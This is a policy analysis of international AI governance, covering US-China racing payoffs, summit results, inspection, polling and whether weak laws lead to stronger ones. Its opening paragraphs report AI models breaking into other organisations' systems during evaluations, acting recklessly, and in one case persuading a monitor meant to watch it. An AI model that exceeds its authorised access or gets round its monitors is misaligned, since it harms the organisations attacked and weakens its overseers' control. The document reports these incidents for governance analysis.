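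OpenAI's disclosure seems to have encouraged others. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and urged other companies to look for similar cases. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing test transcripts, so live monitoring apparently hadn't prompted anyone to act at the time. Days later the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, although the model was meant to have internet access, it did things it wasn't authorised to do.

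In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment of its cases and added a fourth. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released models have. Despite the configuration error, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the new assessment contradicted Anthropic's July explanation, and in one case the model's own reasoning persuaded a monitor meant to watch it.

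A company's first account of an incident may be wrong, even if the company is candid. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks, with access to more transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the serious ones, or at least review the findings.

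The laws may not guarantee even the first step. SB 53 requires a company to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and to report a model's deception of its developer if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody might not have to be reported under either rule. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

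### How each side reads the record

An incrementalist can argue that step-by-step measures are working, though unevenly. Classifiers now stop models from giving some help with weapons, blackmail has disappeared from a test in which it was once common, and outside reviewers see far more than they did a year ago. The summer's incidents did limited damage and exposed faults in companies' monitoring before their models became more dangerous. Amodei argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice. The alignment experiments partly support him, since different training produced very different behaviour.

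Supporters of an international regime can point out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to hold back models without adequate safeguards, then dropped the promise before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic later announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and continued. Supporters can also cite the index, in which Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest scores. Within a month of its publication, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

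Incrementalists have the stronger argument about known faults. Researchers can often reduce a fault once they can measure it, and a good deal of evidence shows that small steps have value. But most of the successes required little sacrifice from the companies. Anthropic says it met ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and a better training method can make a product more attractive. There is hardly any record of a company giving up a large lead because its safety evidence was too weak. Incrementalists would most need that kind of restraint if a future model were dangerous and the company's rivals were close behind.

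Anthropic's policy now includes part of the case for wider rules. It says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers and for countries to harmonise their standards.

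## Whether the major powers could reach an agreement

Common standards for every frontier developer would need the consent of at least the United States and China, where the leading companies are based. Both countries would be safer if both held back, but each has reason to fear holding back alone. Their chances of reaching a deal depend on how strong that fear is and whether anything can weaken it.

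### When racing is the best choice

Suppose two rival governments can each either hold back their AI companies or let them race to build superintelligence. If only one government ends up with superintelligence, and controls it, that government scores 100 points and its rival scores 0. If both hold back, each scores 60 for slower and safer progress. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either country races, there is also a 10% chance of a catastrophe that scores −100 for everyone. These numbers are illustrative.

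A country that races alone scores 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 on average. If both race, each scores 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35. A country that holds back while its rival races scores −10, because it shares the danger and can't win the prize. In the table, the American score comes first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | −10, 80 |
| United States races | 80, −10 | 35, 35 |

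If China holds back, the United States scores 80 by racing and only 60 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 35 by racing and −10 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 35, although both would prefer 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Governments can end up in it even if they fully understand the danger.

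Now suppose both governments come to believe that a race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 60, 60 | −30, 40 |
| United States races | 40, −30 | 5, 5 |

Racing against a country that holds back is now worth 40, less than the 60 from mutual restraint, so if both countries are holding back, neither gains by racing. With these scores, that is true whenever the believed risk is above 20%. But mutual racing is stable too, because a government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (5) than by holding back (−30). This is an assurance game, in which each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

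At a 30% risk of catastrophe, a government should hold back only if it is at least 64% sure that its rival will do the same. At a 50% risk, it needs to be only 29% sure. Governments that fear catastrophe more therefore need less trust in each other, though they need almost none only if disaster is close to certain. Tegmark has roughly that situation in mind when he calls the AGI race a suicide race.

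Both governments also have to think the risk from misalignment is high. If the United States puts it at 30% and China puts it at 10%, China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States then does better by racing too. An American president who became very worried about misalignment would still have to persuade Chinese leaders to worry about it as well.

The model favours racing because it assumes that a race between two countries is no more dangerous than a race by one. If one country racing alone carried a 30% risk, and a second racer raised that risk above about 53%, the second country would do better to stay out even if it was sure to lose. Advocates of a unilateral stop could appeal to this possibility, but they would have to show that joining the race adds that much danger.

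### What inspection can and can't change

Inspection can make restraint stable even when governments think the risk is only 10%. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of discovering a secret race early enough for the other country to start racing on equal terms. A cheater scores 35 if caught in time and 80 otherwise, so cheating is worth 80 − 45d on average. This is less than the 60 from mutual restraint once d exceeds 44%. Sanctions would lower that threshold further. Inspectors deter cheating much less if they find a violation only after the cheater has a long head start.

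A deal requires both governments to prefer mutual restraint to an open race, even if inspection is imperfect and the governments are unfriendly. A government that is well ahead may not prefer restraint. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning a race that carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, it would score 62 from racing, slightly more than the 60 from a deal with perfect compliance. China would score only 8 from the race and would benefit greatly from the deal. Better inspection couldn't make the deal more attractive to the United States than the race. The United States would have to become more worried about catastrophe, less confident of winning, or less convinced of the value of winning. Trump's September remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests he values winning highly.

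This complicates Amodei's wish to coordinate with China while keeping export controls. The controls lengthen the American lead, which gives China more reason to want a deal and the United States less. They also give Beijing reason to suspect that any American proposal to slow down is an attempt to keep China second.

Countries would decide repeatedly over several years whether to comply with an agreement, which makes cooperation easier because each can retaliate later if another cheats. This benefit disappears if one country thinks it is about to gain a decisive lead, since it would no longer fear retaliation. An agreement would probably be easier to keep while superintelligence still looks some distance away.

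### Four levels of agreement

Amodei ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments in four levels, by how hard they would be to reach. The table shows what each level would require and how far the United States and China had got toward it by early December 2026.

| Level | What each country gives up | What the other has to check | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Little, because neither gains much from them | Little, unless the use has military value | An understanding about human involvement in military decisions |
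| Shared testing before release | Some secrecy and some time | Whether companies run the tests and act on the results | A plan to exchange testing practices |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Some of its fastest progress | How companies use their models internally | No agreement |
| Full pacing or a pause | The chance of winning soon | Training and research everywhere, including at hidden sites | No agreement |

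The lower levels mostly avoid the prisoner's dilemma. Neither government wants AI to help a terrorist make a virus, so neither is much tempted to cheat on a ban. For the same reason, such a ban has almost no effect on the race. The temptation to cheat appears at the third level and is strongest at the fourth.

Advocates of an international regime think Amodei misjudges how much of this is necessary. If alignment needs many years of slower progress, as Lifland expects, the first two levels are only preparation, and the third helps only if the speed limit is very low.

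They also disagree with him about the order of events, since Lifland would pause American development first and negotiate afterwards. In the assurance game, such a pause can make China more confident that the United States will hold back. A pause that uses up part of a lead is more convincing than a speech because it involves a sacrifice. The risk is also limited, since Lifland would end the pause if China seemed determined to race. But the plan assumes that American officials could tell determined racing from hard bargaining before the lead ran out.

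Krueger's argument that a stop is easier to enforce than subtler rules suggests another mistake in the ranking. To enforce a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, inspectors would need to know which model a company's researchers are using and for what. Inspectors enforcing a stop would mainly need to find large groups of chips and make sure they aren't training anything. So the third level may be harder to check than the fourth, even though politicians would find it easier to accept.

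Amodei's ranking of political difficulty fits the record so far, since governments have made progress only on the first two levels. He is less consistent about what is possible, because he insists that people's choices can change the risk from AI but has written as if no one's choices could make a halt possible. His position has softened a little. In November he called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. In December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted that it would last.

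### What the summits produced

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up more at each meeting.

The first of these summits, held in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, set up a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says the board seemed designed to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room". A more hopeful account of the summit from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credits the leaders with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

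Amodei published his September essay less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026) said in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussion, that Trump showed no interest in the essay either. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials from the two countries nevertheless held talks on AI shortly before the summit.

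The official American record of the September summit, The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has only three sentences on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes them in full. The fact sheet is much more specific about coal. China plans to import at least 10 million metric tons from the United States in both 2027 and 2028.

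Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Prosecutors can punish a company after it breaks a law, but few existing laws forbid building a dangerous model. Xi said publicly that AI must stay under human control.

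On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the purpose of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods of testing models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying these are the tests companies run on advanced models "before their release". Amodei's second level concerns such tests. But sharing methods falls far short of agreeing on a common test, and neither country has offered to hold back a model that fails one.

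At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer switches on a system that then chooses hundreds.

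BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety management, but it isn't clear what the guardrails would forbid. The article also reported that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. A new American rule, which took effect on the day of the summit, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the centres are outside China.

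None of this changes the scores in the tables much, since neither country has given up any part of the race. But the incident channel, which Amodei applauds, could reduce the chance that one government mistakes a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. If both sides report honestly, it would also give them the same evidence about how dangerous AI is becoming. A government may not report honestly if it fears embarrassment or wants to hide how capable its models are.

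### What the two governments say they want

Trump's public statements make an international AI regime look unlikely. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and at the United Nations in September 2026 he again opposed what he calls a globalist scheme to control AI. But he doesn't object to all international inspection. A year earlier, he proposed to the General Assembly that AI be used to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. He seems to object to limits on American AI and to international bodies that would set them. A deal made directly between the American and Chinese presidents wouldn't need such a body, which may be why the AI 2040 plan and the MIRI draft agreement, which both start with the two governments, have better prospects than a scheme run by the United Nations.

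The United Nations is not offering such a scheme. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can make binding rules. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China's proposals emphasize developing countries' access to AI, and Roytburg reports that Beijing is trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source models. Open models are hard to reconcile with either of the top two levels, because once a developer releases a model, neither government can limit how people use it.

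China's official warnings about the dangers of AI have become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

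The essay is some evidence that the party leadership is willing to have its officials take the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence that China would accept limits. A country that is behind has good reason to talk about danger, since a slowdown would hurt the leading country most, and Chinese leaders also use "under human control" to mean under state control. American officials will notice this. Still, the essay makes it harder to claim, as Amodei did in January, that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI whatever anyone else did.

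### What specialists expect

Singer, one of the two Carnegie researchers, thinks Beijing's charge of "fearmongering" probably reflects its rivalry with Washington more than a fixed view of AI. China strongly opposes anything that looks like an attempt to contain its economy. He expects its position may well change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the payoff tables, China's estimate of the risk would then rise from 10% towards 30%. Evidence from Chinese laboratories would be far more persuasive than an essay by an American chief executive.

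His colleague Leicht focuses on what has to happen in the United States first. The companies need to agree on what "paced" development means, which could be a limit on capability, compute or how they divide their resources. They also need a way to check compliance. Then the government has to want a slowdown, remove the legal barriers to coordination, write the companies' consensus into law and take it abroad. Leicht thinks Congress is unlikely to act in time, and warns that a single major developer outside the consensus would leave almost as much risk as before.

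Both think verifying compliance is very important, and Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI research. Developing verification tools is valuable even while governments refuse to negotiate, because in an assurance game their positions can change quickly. If an incident frightened both governments, they might want a deal within weeks, but the equipment takes years to develop and would have to exist already.

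Other analysts were cautious about predicting either success or failure. Before the Washington summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) added that the two leaders should not be counted out either. After the summit, analysts consulted for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but also looming competition. Both views are hard to dispute, but neither helps much in estimating how likely an agreement is.

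### Congress and the legal form of a deal

A US president has several ways to make an international agreement. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are there. Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses. A president can also make some agreements alone, as Trump did with the dialogue and the incident channel. Presidents can make and abandon these quickly. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice, each time on a president's decision.

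A deal at the first two levels could probably start with presidential action. The top two would need Congress whatever the deal was called, because a president alone can't make training a large model punishable by prison or set up and fund a new inspection agency. China would know that presidential promises can be reversed, and it might reasonably refuse to surrender chips in return for one that could expire in January 2029. American negotiators would worry that, although China's leadership could turn an agreement into law quickly, no independent press or court there would reveal whether officials were obeying it.

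Congress has mostly been working on competition with China. As of 3 December, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill and seeking Trump's approval, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Some supporters of an international regime would welcome such controls, since smuggled or rented chips are hard for inspectors to trace. The controls might also give Washington leverage if it were willing to relax them in exchange for inspections, which it is not currently offering to do.

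### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The nine-point gap may mean little because the surveys are different, but so are the statements. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose slowing it, for example because they expect China to carry on.

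A Future of Life Institute survey in October 2025 came closer to asking about a high safety standard. It also found 64%, for Americans who thought that superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't be developed at all. The institute campaigns for that policy.

Support for a treaty would be a further step. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs, electricity bills or fake videos, and may never have thought about misalignment. Supporting a treaty would mean accepting Chinese inspectors in American data centres, giving up some economic growth, and trusting that hidden Chinese projects are small. Opponents would constantly mention these drawbacks, and support for a general idea usually falls when people hear its drawbacks. Voters may also care too little about the issue to punish a senator for voting against the treaty.

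The polls show that a president who wanted a deal would start with a sympathetic public. That sympathy doesn't guarantee the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs, and the polls don't measure opinion in China, where public opinion would have less influence anyway.

### What would raise or lower the odds

A serious incident at a Chinese company would probably raise the odds of an agreement the most, especially if the company's own engineers concluded that the model had deliberately escaped their control. A comparable American incident would do less to persuade the Chinese government, which changed its policy little after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. An incident could also lower the odds. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals or power stations, China might treat it as an attack, and the new incident channel has not yet been seriously tested.

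Progress on inspection would help almost regardless of politics. Even a modest trial, in which American and Chinese officials each checked one declared data centre in the other country, would replace guesses about d with experience. A US law that put embedded evaluators in every frontier company would also give American negotiators a practice to show China and ask it to match. However, a discovery that let developers train powerful models on far fewer chips would make cheating easier to hide and could undo years of such work.

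A narrower American lead might make Washington more interested in a deal, since it would have less to gain from a race. But a narrower lead would also leave less time to negotiate, and might instead persuade Congress to tighten chip controls again. A crisis over Taiwan would be bad for almost any agreement, because Washington and Beijing would stop talking and because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

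Trump and Xi expect to meet once more before the end of 2026, at an international summit in the United States. The clearest sign of progress toward an agreement there would be a commitment to stop doing something, even something small, such as releasing models that have failed an agreed test for biological weapons. The time for larger commitments may be short, because Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, a few weeks before the next American president takes office.

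## Whether small steps lead to stronger rules or replace them

The AI rules governments have adopted so far are much weaker than anything supporters of an international regime want. Weak rules might lead to stronger ones. They might also crowd out stronger rules by reducing the support or effort available for them.

### What weak rules might do

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, wants a global ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe. In June 2026 he wrote that he expects weaker rules to do little about misalignment directly, though a required safety test has some small chance of catching a catastrophic problem. He thinks they are more valuable for making stronger rules possible later. No government can enforce a ban without knowing who can build dangerous AI, so even a modest duty to monitor developers or chips would help. Published test results and whistleblower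 protections make the public more likely to hear about a frightening incident in time to act on it. Politicians who have voted for one AI law may also find a stricter one easier to accept.

Dickens doesn't rely much on the hope that weak rules will lead to strong ones. He can think of weak rules that came before strong ones and others that led nowhere, and where strong rules did follow, a change in public attitudes may have caused both. He is equally unsure about regulation fatigue, in which people say that AI already has rules and needs no more. He worries more that time spent campaigning for a weak law could go to a strong one, especially since superintelligence may not be far off. But endorsing a bill takes an organisation almost no effort, and he points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act weren't competing with any stricter bill.

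So he welcomes weak rules but would rather push for strong ones himself. He admits his arguments are far from definitive, and that someone already working in policy should probably choose based on their own situation.

A rough calculation shows how much crowding out would make a weak law harmful. If the law lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points and an international regime would lower it by 15, the law does net harm only if it cuts the chance of getting the regime by more than 0.5/15, or 3.3 percentage points. If that chance was 5% to begin with, the law would have to cut it by two-thirds. Greenblatt, however, estimates that the risk is 68 points lower under strong international cooperation than under almost no political will. If the regime would lower the risk by that much, the law would do net harm by cutting the 5% chance by just over a seventh. People who think a regime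 would remove nearly all the danger therefore have good reason to worry about even slight crowding out.

### Asking for a little first

The foot-in-the-door effect occurs when agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californians to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front yards. Of those asked outright, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving.

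Later experiments rarely found such a large effect. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of them and found a weak average effect, with nearly half the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. A second meta-analysis, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed, that would mean about 58% of those who first got the small request and 42% of the others. Both requests also had to serve a good cause. Ferguson's *Influences of past moral behavior* (2024) likewise found that one good deed reliably led to another only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests that would help others, where the effect was moderate (0.44 standard deviations).

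This is weak evidence that one AI law leads to the next. The usual explanation of the effect is that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as helpful. A senator may similarly want to look consistent, but a different senator may cast the next vote, after an election and a lobbying campaign. A treaty is even less like the experiments, because admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centres differs in kind, not just in size, from asking companies to publish their safety policies.

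One can also start with a large request, expect a refusal and then ask for less. Dillard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 for this tactic, but only when the second request came soon after the first. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), which covers 35 years of research, reports a correlation of 0.126 for whether people said yes and no significant effect on whether they then did what they had agreed to. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a fairly demanding AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. That fits the pattern, except that a year is much longer than the delays in these experiments. If the tactic works in politics, campaigners who ask for a treaty may mostly help other people pass modest laws.

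### Crowding out in experiments

The best evidence that small steps crowd out stronger rules comes from climate policy. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments, most of which tested whether a mild policy lowers support for a carbon tax. The mild policy was a "nudge" that signs households up for renewable energy unless they opt out. Some participants decided only on the tax. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and still others had to decide on the nudge before the tax.

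| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, milder wording | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, wording that stressed the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 2, wording that stressed the tax's costs | About 400 | 45% | 26% |
| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| 3B, alumni of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
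| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support for the carbon tax fell every time, though in both parts of experiment 1B and in experiment 4 the drop could have been chance. Across all the climate experiments, support fell by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. A nudge towards saving for retirement left support for the tax unchanged, at about 44%, so people weren't just reluctant to back two policies at once. Considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the climate nudge.

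Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of a painless solution. In experiment 1A, participants rated the nudge and the tax about equally effective, although the tax would cut emissions far more. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax went back up to 72%, and support for the nudge barely changed.

For AI, this suggests that advocates may undermine stronger measures if they present a weak law, such as a transparency law, as the answer to catastrophic risk. They probably don't if they call it a useful start and explain what it leaves undone. A safety institute could also undermine stronger measures by telling legislators it has the problem under control.

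The results apply to legislatures somewhat better than those of the foot-in-the-door studies do, because they concern policies and more than half of the alumni in experiment 3B had held jobs in which they influenced policy. But the choices were hypothetical, and people made them within minutes. After two years in force, a real law might look inadequate, which could raise demand for a stricter one. The experiments also left out lobbyists who offer a weak law because it may head off a strong one, and none of the experiments concerned AI.

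The AI-specific work is theoretical and concerns a different danger, that a weak rule makes products less safe even if its political support doesn't change. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. If only the specialist has to meet a low safety standard, the final product can end up less safe than with no rule. One reason is that the developer can put less into safety when it knows the specialist must make up the difference. This is a reason to regulate the companies that train models, as SB 53 does, rather than only how other businesses use them.

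### Whether radicals help moderates

Even if small steps don't lead to large ones, large demands might help small steps. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first experiment, about 1,100 people read about two animal rights groups. One was always the same peaceful group. The other had either moderate or radical aims, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence.

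In the first experiment, support for the peaceful group was slightly higher when the other group used radical tactics than when it did not (5.25 versus 5.01). In the second experiment, on the climate movement, the figures were 73 and 69 on a different scale. Both gaps are about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims in the first experiment made people identify somewhat more with the peaceful group but had no clear effect on how much they supported it.

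Campaigners for an AI treaty, such as MIRI's governance team, have radical aims but use only conventional tactics like publishing papers and drafting legal texts. The experiments therefore give them little reason to think that asking for a halt makes modest AI laws more popular.

Other studies of tactics found roughly similar results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with 485 and 455 people. Radical protesters raised support for the moderates in one experiment, but only lowered support for themselves in the other. In surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022, greater awareness of the group was associated with more support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth.

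These studies all measure whether people like a moderate group. They don't show whether talk of a ban makes politicians take the danger more seriously, which is probably what most advocates of a treaty are counting on.

### Ozone and nuclear testing

International agreements provide better evidence on treaties than psychology does, though there are few of them and each has its own explanation.

Ozone protection is the usual example of a small step that led to stronger rules. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs, the main chemicals that destroy ozone, though its negotiators agreed to aim for a binding protocol by 1987. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990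 the parties agreed that rich countries would end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that deadline forward to 1996.

The Montreal Protocol made its limits fairly easy to tighten. A two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds countries that voted against it. Members also restricted CFC trade with non-members, which made staying out expensive. A few companies produced most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

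An AI treaty could copy some of this. The chip industry is even more concentrated, and MIRI's draft would deny chips to countries that stay out. But a company that stops selling one refrigerant can sell another, while a government that forgoes superintelligence may believe it is giving up a decisive advantage. MIRI's draft also requires both the United States and China to agree before any limit changes for more than thirty days. That protects each country from the other, but it makes it much harder to tighten the limits steadily, as the ozone treaty did.

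Nuclear testing went differently. By the early 1960s many people feared radioactive fallout. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets offered three.

The 1963 partial ban on nuclear testing removed most of the fallout, and much of the public pressure against testing faded as a result. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the ban than before it. Diplomats didn't finish a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it still isn't in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not.

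A ban on a few dangerous uses of AI, the lowest of Amodei's four levels of agreement, could have a similar effect. The ban would be well worth having if it prevented the cyberattacks and biological threats that frighten voters, but preventing them might also remove the fear that could otherwise lead governments to limit the race itself.

The partial test ban was not necessarily a mistake. Talks on a comprehensive ban had already failed over inspections, so the realistic alternative in 1963 may have been no treaty and more fallout. Nearly every country eventually stopped testing anyway, and from 1999 to 2024 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. The lesson for AI is mainly about inspection, since negotiators with a reliable way to detect underground tests might have banned them thirty years earlier.

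### Shallow and deep agreements

Countries comply with most of the treaties they sign, but in 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this may only be because the treaties require little of them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs no enforcement because nobody has much to gain by breaking it, while a deep one creates a temptation to cheat and needs penalties strong enough to offset it.

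Suppose each month of lead over a rival is worth 2 points to a government, and a government that cheats has a 50% chance of a 10-point penalty. The government would keep a promise to slow down by one month, because cheating would gain it 2 points and lose it 5 on average. It would break a promise to slow down by six months, because cheating would gain it 12 points for the same expected penalty. Perfect compliance with the first promise would therefore be almost no evidence about whether governments would keep the second.

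In climate policy, for example, international agreements expanded over more than twenty years to cover many more countries without becoming much stricter. The 1992 framework convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them only for rich countries, and every country that stayed in for the whole first period met its target, some by buying credits. Several former communist countries had met theirs before they signed, because their industries had collapsed. The United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. The Paris Agreement of 2015 then brought in nearly every country by letting each one choose its own target.

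The commitments on AI are shallow by this measure. The White House Accord is voluntary, and the American dialogue with China doesn't limit what either country builds. Both could have perfect compliance records in 2028 without having slowed anyone down. A violation that the other parties noticed and punished would be a better sign, because it would at least show that the rules had required something a party didn't want to do.

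Other scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, had argued that countries mostly break treaties because the rules are unclear or they lack the means to comply, and that help works better than punishment. That seems right for a country struggling to replace its refrigerators, but less convincing for a government that could gain a decisive advantage by cheating once. Downs and his colleagues still saw some use in shallow agreements. In later work they argued that a treaty can become deeper if it starts with the few countries most willing to accept strict rules and admits others gradually. This advice suits AI poorly, because any useful agreement has to include the United States and China from early on, however reluctant they are.

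### What happened to the American state laws

The American states provide a small test of this question. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As Salib (2025) describes it in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, that version required companies to take "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of mass casualties, and the state could sue for $10 million to $30 million. California enacted its first AI safety law, SB 53, in September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed RAISE in December after agreeing with the legislature to bring it close to California's law, with much smaller fines.

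Dickens is right that no stricter bill was competing with SB 53 in California, but SB 53 did help to weaken a stricter bill in New York. Hochul might otherwise have vetoed the New York bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can be sure that New York would have ended up with a stronger law.

Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in 2026 that had much the same transparency rules and added compulsory outside audits. Charlie Bullock, an AI policy researcher, found that a draft federal bill from June 2026 copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word. That is some of the clearest evidence that one AI law makes the next easier to write. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also says that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model moved Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic sponsor, to support it.

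### Federal preemption

Preemption, where federal law overrides state law, is the most direct way a weak federal AI law could displace stronger ones, because states would lose the power to pass them.

The first attempt to block state AI laws offered nothing in exchange. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) recounts that Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, which the Senate struck from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. The vote was 99 to 1, according to the Center for American Progress. Republicans tried again that winter through the annual defence bill but gave up when members of their own party objected, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025).

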